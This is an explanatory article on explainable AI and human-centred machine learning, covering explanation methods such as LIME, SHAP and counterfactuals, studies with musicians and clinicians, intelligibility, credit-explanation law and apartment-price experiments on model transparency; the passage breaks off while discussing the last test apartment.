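# Explainable AI and human-centred machine learning: intelligibility and trust as goals of human-machine interaction

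## Machine learning models and the ways of explaining them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. Human-centred machine learning is the practice of designing and judging these models with people's goals, work and abilities in mind, and not only the models' accuracy. Both are concerned with trust and with intelligibility, which is how well a particular person can understand and monitor a system for their own purposes. According to a common argument, explanations help people understand a system, and people who understand it trust it about as much as it deserves. They then follow its good advice and reject its bad advice, so person and model make better decisions together. Each step in this argument is a claim about how people behave, which experiments can test.

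An explanation here means information that a person receives about why a model produced an output or how the model behaves in general. The field tends to use broad definitions like this one. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) use a definition that covers any technical means of making AI understandable to people, and they leave aside the philosophical question of what an explanation is.

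### Models, training and test accuracy

A machine learning model is a procedure that turns an input into an output, and whose details come from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. In lending, the input is a list of facts about an applicant (the field calls them features) and the output is a score or a decision. Here is an invented lending model, small enough to work by hand:

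score = 2 × income in ten-thousands − 3 × missed payments + 1

The lender approves anyone who scores above 5. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan.

In a real model, numbers like the 2 and the −3 are called weights, and training sets them using past cases with known outcomes. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, released such a dataset for a public challenge. According to *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), it contains credit information on around 10,000 applicants for loans against their homes, with a label for whether each applicant fell 90 days or more behind on repayment. A typical training algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels, adjusts the weights to shrink the errors, and repeats.

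A model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore hold some cases back, usually by splitting the data at random, and test the finished model on them. Test accuracy is the share of held-back cases that the model gets right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, trained models on 500 cases and tested them on 50. They kept the models that got exactly 35 right, an accuracy of 70%.

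Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a developer needs only the predictions and the true labels to compute an accuracy score. The score does not measure how the model arrived at its predictions, so it can miss flaws in that process. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a model they trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-back posts, but the words that drove its predictions included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

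### Black boxes and readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons for calling a model a black box: it may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The toy lending formula is simple enough for a schoolchild to compute, but it would become a black box if the lender refused to publish it. Rudin's real example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company disclosed it.

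Complexity is the harder problem because disclosure does not solve it. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, states that no human can follow these from input to output. Some developers publish all the weights of their language models, but the models are still black boxes in this sense.

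One response is to train only models that people can read. Rudin prints a complete model that predicts arrest within two years using three rules. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS. Another of her examples is a scoring system that adds or subtracts one point for each of five items. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means about 95%. Algorithms learned both models from data, although they look like rules of thumb written by a person.

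How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model depends on the task. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry to the FICO challenge that consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Rudin argues that gaps are usually small when the data are a table of meaningful features. She concedes that complex networks have large advantages on images, though she thinks developers can make those networks somewhat readable too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods, from plain weighted sums and decision trees to programs that search for a mathematical formula, on 216 real datasets. They found a fairly stable ranking of the methods for predicting quantities, but not for sorting cases into classes, which is what a lender does.

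The other response is to keep the complex model and explain it afterwards with a separate method, which is called post-hoc explanation. Developers often choose this approach because the complex model scores better on their data, takes less manual preparation or is available ready-made. Lenders have had less freedom to do so because US law requires them to explain credit decisions. Vaughan and Wallach say in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that the financial industry therefore relies mainly on simple models.

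The boundary between readable models and the rest is not sharp. A weighted sum is a simple kind of model, but nobody can take in one with thousands of features, and Lipton observes that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Five explanations of one refusal

An explanation is global if it describes how the model behaves across all cases, and local if it concerns one output. The FICO challenge asked entrants for both, according to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). The refused applicant in the toy example could receive any of these:

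| Kind of explanation | What the applicant would read | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible formula | Score = 2 × income in ten-thousands − 3 × missed payments + 1; we approve above 5 | Global |
| Feature contributions | Income +8, missed payments −6, constant +1 | Local |
| Counterfactual | With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored 6 and we would have approved the loan | Local |
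| Similar past case | We refused an earlier applicant with an income of 42,000 and two missed payments | Local |
| Written rationale | Your income is adequate, but two missed payments pull your score below the level we require | Local |

All five are easy to produce for a formula this short. A black box has no short formula, so a global explanation of it has to be an approximation. A common one is a surrogate, a small decision tree or rule list trained to reproduce the big model's outputs instead of the true labels. Another ranks the features by importance. The developer shuffles one column of the data, such as missed payments, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. Many authors also use "feature importance" for the size of a feature's contribution to a single prediction.

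### Feature contributions: LIME and SHAP

Two methods dominate the explanation of single predictions from complex models. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of them, LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The method relies on the idea that a model can be far from linear overall and still be nearly linear around a single case. In their medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Applied to the toy lending scores, LIME should recover the weights 2 and −3 for every applicant, because that formula is linear everywhere. Ribeiro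 and colleagues warn that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, a weighted sum may not describe it well.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The order can matter, for example if a model subtracts 4 points only when an applicant has both a low income and missed payments. Starting from an applicant with neither, adding the first feature changes nothing, and adding the second lowers the score by 4 points. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each feature gets −2. The contributions and the starting value always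 add up to the model's actual output. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so programs estimate the values from a sample for most complex models.

A feature's contribution depends on the starting point it is measured from. For a weighted sum whose features vary independently, Lundberg and Lee show that a contribution is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment, which gives an average score of 8. The refused applicant's income now contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, and the missed payments contribute −3 × (2 − 1) = −3. The total is again 8 − 2 − 3 = 3, but income, which contributed +8 in the table, now lowers the score. Both figures are correct, because +8 compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing and −2 compares them with the average applicant.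 A reader who sees only the number cannot tell which comparison it is based on.

When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and a list of many thousands of contributions would be unreadable. A saliency map shows them as a coloured overlay on the picture. Some methods compute how much a slight change in each pixel would alter the output, and others cover up patches and record how the prediction changes. The map shows only where the influential pixels are. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. For text, the equivalent is to highlight the words that most influenced the output.

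### Counterfactuals and similar cases

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation gives different values for some features and states the output that would have followed with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. A program can find such an explanation by trying inputs and looking at the outputs, without access to the model's internal workings.

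There is usually more than one counterfactual. The toy applicant would also have got the loan with two missed payments and any income above 50,000. The formula does not determine whether one missed payment is a smaller change than 10,000 in income, so somebody has to choose a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open and suggest offering several counterfactuals, considering what the person can change. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, for example, but their income may still rise.

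Example-based explanations present other cases, usually a similar one from the training data that got the same prediction. A variant presents the training cases that most influenced the prediction. A range of typical cases with their outcomes can also serve as a rough global explanation. The cases are a complete explanation for a nearest-neighbour model, a simple model that finds, say, the five most similar past applicants and returns the most common outcome among them.

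### Written rationales and the reasoning of language models

A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, and a language model can write one about its own answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes two forms. A natural language explanation is free text that gives reasons for the answer. Chain-of-thought reasoning is a series of steps the model writes before it answers. Developers now train many models to do this because it improves their results on hard problems.

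The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how two models respond to a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer for each line of the riddle. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and prefers the coffee beans. In both cases, the model generates the explanatory text by the same process as the answer. The text can therefore be fluent without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually produced the answer.

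### A model advises and a person decides

In most experiments on explanations, a model gives advice, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the decision. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, with 348 online participants, is typical. In one of its tasks, a participant reads a short profile of a person from US census data, with seven features such as age, education and occupation. The participant predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the model's prediction with an explanation, and have to pick out the features the explanation mentioned to show they have read it. Finally, they make a second prediction and rate their confidence again. The researchers can compare the predictions before and after the advice to measure its influence. They chose tasks that people alone would get right 60 to 70% of the time, so that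 advice from a 70% accurate model would be useful but often wrong.

Each adviser in this experiment was a single decision tree, a type of model that people can read if the tree is small. The researchers used SHAP to find the three features that contributed most to each prediction, and had the language model GPT-4o describe those contributions in a few sentences. Participants read these sentences but never saw the tree.

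## How human-centred machine learning made understanding a design goal

The participants who read GPT-4o's sentences about a decision tree had no part in making the tree. Other people had picked the task, chosen the seven features and assembled the training cases. Human-centred machine learning began as an effort to draw attention to this kind of work. The name comes from a workshop at the 2016 CHI conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. In the workshop proposal, *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) object that people often picture machine learning as algorithms working on their own with passively collected data. That picture leaves out the people who tune the algorithms, gather the data and decide what the model should predict.

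The fullest definition came in 2018, when two of the organisers, Fiebrink and Gillies, edited a journal issue on the subject. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning*, they write that the approach involves fitting algorithms and systems to people's goals and abilities, using human-centred methods to design and evaluate the systems, and building hybrids of person and machine that get better results than either could alone, which later researchers call complementary performance. They count as users both the people who operate a system and the people it affects.

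One paper in the issue shows how a person's goal can change the algorithm. Kim and Pardo wanted to help people mark every place in a long recording where a certain sound occurs. Their program proposes the stretches it rates as most likely to contain the sound, the person corrects the proposals, and the program uses the corrections to choose the next ones. People finished about twice as fast as they did by hand. If the goal had been a fully automatic annotator, the usual choice would have been to have people label the stretches whose classification was least certain, because those labels would improve the program the most.

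### A loop of examples and corrections

Kim and Pardo's program is close to interactive machine learning, the branch of the field that the 2016 workshop drew on most. A person supplies some examples with the right outputs, and the algorithm trains a model on them, often within seconds. The person tries the model on new inputs, notices where it goes wrong, adds or changes examples and trains it again. Fails and Olsen introduced the term in 2003 with Crayons, a tool for building image classifiers. The method suits skills that people can demonstrate but cannot easily code, such as hand gestures.

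In interactive machine learning, the person decides what the model should see next, whereas in active learning the algorithm picks the cases and the person only labels them. Gillies and colleagues describe the computer as part of a human design process.

They also call the process co-adaptive. The person changes the model's behaviour while learning to use the tool better and revising their own goals. Someone building a gesture classifier, for example, may find that two planned gestures are hard to tell apart and drop one. Learning theory, by contrast, often assumes a fixed concept that the model should match as closely as possible.

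The loop depends on the person knowing what the model has learned so far. Suppose someone teaches a webcam model to tell a raised left hand from a raised right hand, but records all the left-hand examples in daylight and all the right-hand ones in lamplight. The model may learn to detect brightness instead. Adding more examples recorded the same way would make the problem worse. The remedy is to record both hands in both kinds of light, but the person will only think of this if they suspect the cause. Gillies and colleagues therefore ask that tools help users work out why a model has failed to learn a concept, what they would gain or lose by posing the problem differently, and what no model could learn from their data. Understanding is a practical requirement of the design because without it the person cannot choose a useful next step.

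### How musicians judged their gesture models

Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, observed people working through this loop. Their software, the Wekinator, lets a user train a model by making gestures in front of a sensor and then test it immediately. In the first study, seven composers used it over ten weekly meetings, mostly to build new electronic instruments. In the second, 21 students used it for a course assignment. In the third, a professional cellist built eight classifiers that recognise bow movements from sensors in the bow.

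The software offered two ways of checking a model. One was cross-validation, which tests the model several times, holding back a different part of the examples each time, and averages the accuracy. The other was to play and see what the model did. The composers never used cross-validation. The students ran it once per task on average and tried the model by hand almost five times. The cellist averaged 1.8 cross-validations and 5.4 trials by hand, although the study required her to try out and rate every version.

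The users could judge qualities by playing that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The cellist cared about the shape of the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible gestures where the model's label changes. She wanted the label to switch cleanly during a bow stroke from "frog" (the end of the bow the player holds) to "middle", and the exact point of the switch mattered less. Suppose a stroke has 100 measurements, and the first 50 should be labelled "frog" and the rest "middle". One model switches late, after measurement 54, so it gets four wrong. Another gets measurements 47, 49, 52 and 54 wrong. Both are 96% accurate, but the first model's label changes once and the second's changes nine times, which would disrupt any sound the label controlled. The cellist smoothed such boundaries by adding carefully labelled examples along them or by changing the algorithm's settings.

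Users also minded some errors more than others. The cellist was less bothered by mistakes that a human cellist might easily make. Composers and students did not care what a model did with gestures they would never perform, and some looked for gestures that worked well and practised those. Composers building instruments even valued complexity and surprise, because an unplanned gesture might produce a sound they could use.

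After the third study, Fiebrink and colleagues took the six of the cellist's classifiers that had gone through enough versions and compared her rating of each version with its cross-validation accuracy. The correlation was positive for two classifiers (0.65 and 0.93) and negative for four (between −0.44 and −0.74), so in those four the versions she preferred tended to score worse. One early training set had the wrong label on every example of one bow position. A model could easily reproduce those labels and score well, but it was useless in practice. In other cases she had probably changed something else along with the movement, such as the string she was playing, and the model had learned that easier distinction.

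The correlations come from one musician and, for some classifiers, only a few versions, so their exact size means little. A separate test set with correct labels and more varied playing would probably have exposed the same faults. But people who create their data as they go rarely have such a test set, and Ramos, Suh and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Perspectives in Human-Centered Machine Learning*, note that progress is hard to measure without one. The finding about boundaries and costs does not depend on the correlations.

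The studies also recorded co-adaptation. Twelve of the students changed their minds about which gestures to use after seeing what their models could do. The cellist's model kept confusing two bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato. When she examined her playing, she found that her spiccato was at fault, and correcting it improved both the model and her cello sound.

Her only explanation of the model was a display of the probability it assigned to each label, so she found out what it had learned by playing to it. People can do this when they can produce a new input in seconds and judge the result by ear, but a doctor cannot invent patients to try a model on.

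### Showing clinicians how a model decides

Multiple sclerosis damages the nervous system and can affect movement. Neurologists assess it partly through set exercises, such as stretching out an arm and then touching the nose, and score each exercise, often from 0 (no disability) to 4 (no function). The same patient may get different scores from two neurologists, or from one neurologist on two occasions. Assess MS, a Microsoft Research project, aimed for a more consistent measure by filming the exercises with a depth camera and predicting the score a clinician would give.

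*Visualizing Ubiquitously Sensed Measures of Motor Ability in Multiple Sclerosis* (Morrison, Huckvale and colleagues, 2018) describes three attempts to make a model's scores for motor ability usable in a consultation. The model samples randomly placed blocks of a video of the patient, each covering part of the picture for a period of time, and measures roughly how often the movement inside a block changes direction. Decision trees then compare these measurements with thresholds. The team chose trees partly because a person can, in theory, follow each step.

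The first attempt was a heat map of the most influential blocks, laid over a picture of a patient. As intended, it let the developers check that the model relied on sensible areas and not on, say, the patient's height. But five clinicians on the project understood little of it, even after several explanations. Clinicians look at the patient's body, but many of the blocks lay beside it, where an unsteady patient would sway and a healthy person would not. One clinician asked whether the height of a box stood for the size of the tremor, which it did not.

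For the second attempt, the team interviewed nine neurologists and found a type of image they liked, which shows a whole movement at once, with repetitions and tremor appearing as waves. The team then marked the parts of the image that the model used, and later tried a series of body images for the same purpose. These showed that the model assessed movements differently from the neurologists. Some blocks served only to determine whether the patient was using the left or the right arm, because the training data mixed the two. The model ignored the third repetition of the movement, probably because patients move at different speeds and their videos no longer line up by then. It also used the top of the head, which is not part of a clinical description of touching one's nose. The team suspected that it was picking up head tremor, which often accompanies the disease but is a different symptom.

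Morrison and colleagues conclude that making the algorithm's process visible does not help clinicians decide, since people and algorithms decide in different ways. Their case better supports a narrower claim, that showing the process does not help when the model's features mean nothing to a clinician. They had picked the features for accuracy, and a doctor could make no sense of the random blocks. A model that measured the distance between finger and nose might have been much easier to explain in clinical terms. They also conclude that nobody can design the algorithm first and leave the explaining to the interface. The process was still useful for finding faults in the model. For example, a model that scores arm movement by head tremor could fail on a patient whose head is steady, and the team proposed a "curator" with both medical and computing knowledge to look for such faults.

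The third attempt gave clinicians context for the score instead of explaining the process. At a workshop, twelve clinical partners sketched the screen they would want, and all the sketches included video of the patient. Junior doctors wanted a plain number with no sign of uncertainty, while senior doctors were more open to seeing how certain the algorithm was. The team then built an application that shows videos from different dates side by side. A red exclamation mark warns of trouble with the recording, too few comparable patients in the training data, or low confidence in the score. Another screen places the patient among the training patients, so that a doctor can see whether a score of 2 is nearly a 3. Patients who get the same score for different reasons, such as tremor or missing the nose, need different treatment, and they would appear on this screen as separate clusters.

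When the twelve participants tried the system with simulated data, they understood the warnings and liked seeing a patient's position between two scores. They liked the videos most and paid little attention to the predicted scores, which the system was built to provide. Nobody had used Assess MS in consultations, so the study doesn't show whether context leads to better clinical decisions than the heat maps would.

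### Explainable AI takes up users' questions

Explainable AI started with the algorithms. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most work in the field relied only on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation, and ignored findings from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Liao and Varshney add that researchers often developed the techniques without a particular use in mind, or mainly for developers who wanted to inspect their own models.

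Their remedy is to begin with what users ask. In one project Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine learning applications and collected more than 50 questions, which they sorted into nine categories. Applied to the lending example, the categories look like this:

| Category | What an applicant or loan officer might ask | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How | How does the model decide in general? | The main rules or features |
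| Why | Why this refusal? | Feature contributions, or similar refused cases |
| Why not | Why was it not an approval? | The features that set this case apart from approved ones |
| How to be that | What would lead to an approval? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | The range of values that gives the same output |
| What if | What if the income were 5,000 higher? | The output for the altered input |
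| Performance | How often is the model right? | Its accuracy, and how uncertain this prediction is |
| Data | Which past loans did it learn from? | The source, size and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What can I use the score for? | A description of its scope and proper use |

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals do not cover the questions in the last three rows, which are close to what the exclamation mark in Assess MS conveyed. Users' needs also change over time. According to Liao and Varshney, a doctor may want an overview when first learning to use a system and, later, the reasons for one patient's risk score.

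Ehsan and Riedl (2020) introduced the phrase "human-centred explainable AI" in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. They argue that the field's name obscures the question "explainable to whom?" The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need different explanations. Their case study used the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They recorded 60 people explaining their moves aloud, collected more than 2,000 pairs of a move and a reason, and trained a neural network to produce similar rationales for a program that plays the game.

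They built two versions of this network. One received only the small area around the frog that the playing program itself used. The other received the whole screen, which they expected to produce more detailed rationales, possibly including facts the playing program had never considered. People who watched the videos noticed the difference in style and generally preferred the detailed rationales, which they felt gave them a stable picture of the program's behaviour. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge giving up some accuracy about the decision process for speed and accessible language. The result also shows a risk in choosing rationales by user preference. Viewers cannot tell when a reason about a distant log played no part in the move, so the rationale they prefer may give them a stable but wrong picture.

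Another extension is social transparency, which Liao and Varshney describe as showing users who else in the organisation did what with the system's advice, when and why. A loan officer might see that a colleague overrode a similar refusal last month because the missed payments dated from a stay in hospital. No explanation of the model could supply that fact, because the model's features do not contain it. In a study built around a design scenario, Liao and her collaborators found that such information could help people make more informed decisions.

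Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies, found in literature searches that ended in January 2024. In the definitions of explainable AI they collected, "understand" occurs 15 times and "trust" four times. Of the articles that described their explanations, about half used interactive ones, and the others used fixed text or pictures. Two thirds of the studies had fewer than 100 participants. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much the participants knew about AI, and 57 reported how well they knew the system's subject, so a reader cannot fully answer Ehsan and Riedl's question for most of them.

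### Where the two fields meet

In 2016, Gillies and colleagues mentioned explanation mostly as a usability problem, since algorithms may be unable to communicate their decisions in a way people can understand. By 2019, Ramos and colleagues had made intelligible systems and explainable decisions one of three themes of the follow-up workshop, citing the European Union's new data protection law as one of the reasons. Liao and Varshney now treat explainable AI as a fast-growing part of human-centred machine learning.

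Human-computer interaction (HCI) and machine learning share an interest in how particular people use explanations for particular tasks. *Bridging the Gap between Human-Computer Interaction and Machine-Learning on Explainable AI* (Albert, Bibal and colleagues, 2023) reports on a meeting of about thirty researchers from both fields. All agreed that the user is central. The HCI researchers stressed fitting explanations to types of user, such as laypeople, domain experts and auditors. The machine learning researchers asked who should define those types and how an explanation method could take them into account.

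Each field also has work that the other does not need. A researcher can prove a property of Shapley values, or measure how closely a surrogate reproduces a black box, without involving any users. Human-centred machine learning often doesn't use explanations. The cellist worked without them, and most of the nine papers in the 2018 issue deal with other things, such as getting good labels for medical texts from untrained workers. In interactive machine learning, explanations are one possible source of feedback. In explanatory debugging, for example, they guide the person's corrections.

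### The argument from explanation to better decisions

What the fields share most is a hope about people who take advice from a model. Its parts are all in Liao and Varshney's chapter, where explanations serve understanding, decision-makers need them to form appropriate trust, and the success of a team of person and model depends on knowing when to follow the advice. Put together, they make up the common argument for explanations, which has four premises:

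1. **Explanations give understanding.** A loan officer who learns why the model refused an applicant, or how it treats applicants in general, can better anticipate and monitor what it does.
2. **Understanding makes trust fit trustworthiness.** Trust is the officer's attitude, a willingness to depend on the model in the belief that it will do what is expected. Trustworthiness is the model's actual ability to do it. An officer who understands the model should trust it more where it is good and less where it is poor.
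3. **Fitting trust gives appropriate reliance.** Reliance is behaviour, namely using the advice. The officer should accept the advice when that is the right thing to do and reject it when it is not.
4. **Appropriate reliance gives better joint decisions.** The officer and the model together should then approve more of the people who will repay, and fewer of those who will not, than they would without the explanations.

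The four premises concern what a person knows, their attitude, what they do and how the decisions turn out, so each needs its own evidence. The first premise failed for the clinicians in the Assess MS project, who could understand little of an accurate picture of the model's process. Even a study that finds people understand a model better after an explanation leaves the other three premises untested.

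## Intelligibility: what it takes for a person to understand a model

Whether an explanation helps someone understand a model depends on who they are and what they want to do with the model, as the clinicians' trouble with the Assess MS heat map suggests. Vaughan and Wallach define a system as intelligible if the people with a stake in it can understand and monitor its behaviour to the extent that their goals require.

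HCI researchers have used the word "intelligibility" since at least 2001, when Bellotti and Edwards applied it to context-aware systems, which adapt to their user's surroundings. They wanted users to be able to see what information such a system holds, how it obtained that information and what it is doing with it. Vaughan and Wallach's definition adds the person's goal. A loan officer may understand a lending model well enough to tell a customer why it rejected their application, but not nearly well enough to judge whether it treats self-employed people fairly, so the model is intelligible to the officer only for the first purpose.

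### Transparency, simplicity and simulatability

Intelligibility is different from transparency and simplicity, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Vaughan and Wallach follow a European Commission expert group in treating intelligibility as one part of transparency. The other parts are traceability (documenting goals, design choices and assumptions) and communication (being open about where a system is used and what its limits are). A company could do both thoroughly without anyone understanding its model.

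Simplicity is a property of the model, such as having few features or short rules. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output, so it also depends on the person. If the toy lending model gives an applicant a score of 3 and the officer expected 4.5, the officer's simulation error is 1.5. The officer might predict better after studying the formula, or after seeing a few hundred decisions without it. Vaughan and Wallach draw a related distinction between a structural mental model, which is an understanding of how a system works, and a functional one, which is knowing enough to use it.

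Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. Designers can change the number of features, the visibility of the weights or the layout of the screen, and researchers can run experiments to test whether each change helps people predict what the model will do, follow it when they should, or notice when it is wrong.

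Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor way to measure their understanding. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complex system. More explanatory material may only make a system seem more trustworthy. The paper describes two better tests, which are questioning people about how the system works and asking them why it might fail.

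### Who needs to understand what

In lending, four kinds of people might need to understand the same model:

| Person | Goal | What they need to understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Which patterns the model learned, and whether they come from a quirk of the data |
| Loan officer | Decide on one application | Whether the model's advice is sound for this applicant |
| Applicant | Contest the refusal or get a loan later | Which facts led to the refusal, and what would change it |
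| Regulator | Check that the lender obeys the law | Whether the model uses forbidden information, such as race or a stand-in for it |

Vaughan and Wallach note that a counterfactual explanation may suit an applicant but is less useful to a data scientist looking for faults.

The best-known example of a developer's need is a medical project from the 1990s, which Vaughan and Wallach retell from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. They tried many kinds of model, including a set of readable rules. When they read the rules, they found that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. Asthma is a major risk factor, so hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the model had learned from the good outcomes of patients who received excellent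 treatment there and tended to recover.

The rule described the data correctly, so testing it on held-back patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. It was dangerous only if used to decide whom to admit. A hospital that sent asthma patients home on the model's advice would have withdrawn the treatment that made them look safe. The researchers could find the fault because they could read the rules and find out how hospitals treat asthma patients. A reader without that knowledge might have mistaken the rule for a real medical finding.

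Readable models can also misrepresent their training data. A generalised additive model, or GAM, fits a separate curve for each feature, such as age, and adds up the curves' values to make a prediction. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) warns that some training methods may produce GAMs that predict accurately but whose curves do not follow the true patterns in the data, which could lead users to trust a wrong explanation. The paper also finds that GAMs that rely on few features often predict worse for minority classes than those that use more, so a simpler model may be easier to read but worse for some of the people it affects.

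Decision makers and the people affected by a decision may need only one fact about a model. Vaughan and Wallach cite a teacher evaluation system that used only students' test scores and gave one teacher dramatically different ratings from one year to the next. If the school's administrators had known that the system used only test scores, they could have given the rating less weight without knowing the formula.

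Sometimes the useful information is about the model's errors. In another of Vaughan and Wallach's examples, researchers found that a commercial program for classifying faces by gender had a particularly high error rate for women with short hair who wore no make-up and were not smiling. A customer deciding whether to buy the program would probably learn more from this finding than from a saliency map.

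### What the law requires

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act give loan applicants a legal right to an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover the systems' accuracy and limits. Article 86 applies when an organisation makes a decision based on such a system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation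 of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

The two articles correspond to two rows of the table, the loan officer and the applicant. Neither article prescribes a technique such as SHAP or a counterfactual. A lender could supply a document that meets the articles' wording but leaves the applicant understanding no more than before, and only a test with applicants would reveal this.

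### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments to test what people gain from seeing how a model works. They recruited 3,800 people in total through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses before each experiment. Participants used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

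The model was a weighted sum. Its two-feature version was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An eight-feature version kept these numbers and added small adjustments for bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and a school. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded figure. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only a black box. Everyone saw the same predictions and all eight facts about each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

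The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and then the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The average results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate of the price |
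| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column partly supports the premise that explanations give understanding. People who saw two weights predicted the model's output far better than anyone else. People who saw eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no explanation, although the model was of a simple kind and they had all the information needed to work out every answer.

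The second column measures how closely people followed the model. The researchers expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature black box, but the gaps of $155,000 and $151,000 do not differ significantly. If anything, visible weights made people stray slightly further. In the paper's appendix, an analysis of all four groups shows a small but significant effect of visibility, about $12,000. People would have done better to copy the model's predictions for these apartments, which missed the real price by less than $180,000 on average.

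The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people notice a large error. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. Apartment 11 had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, and participants saw $1.5 million. Apartment 12 has no real sale price, but three bathrooms in so small a space could hardly justify that figure.

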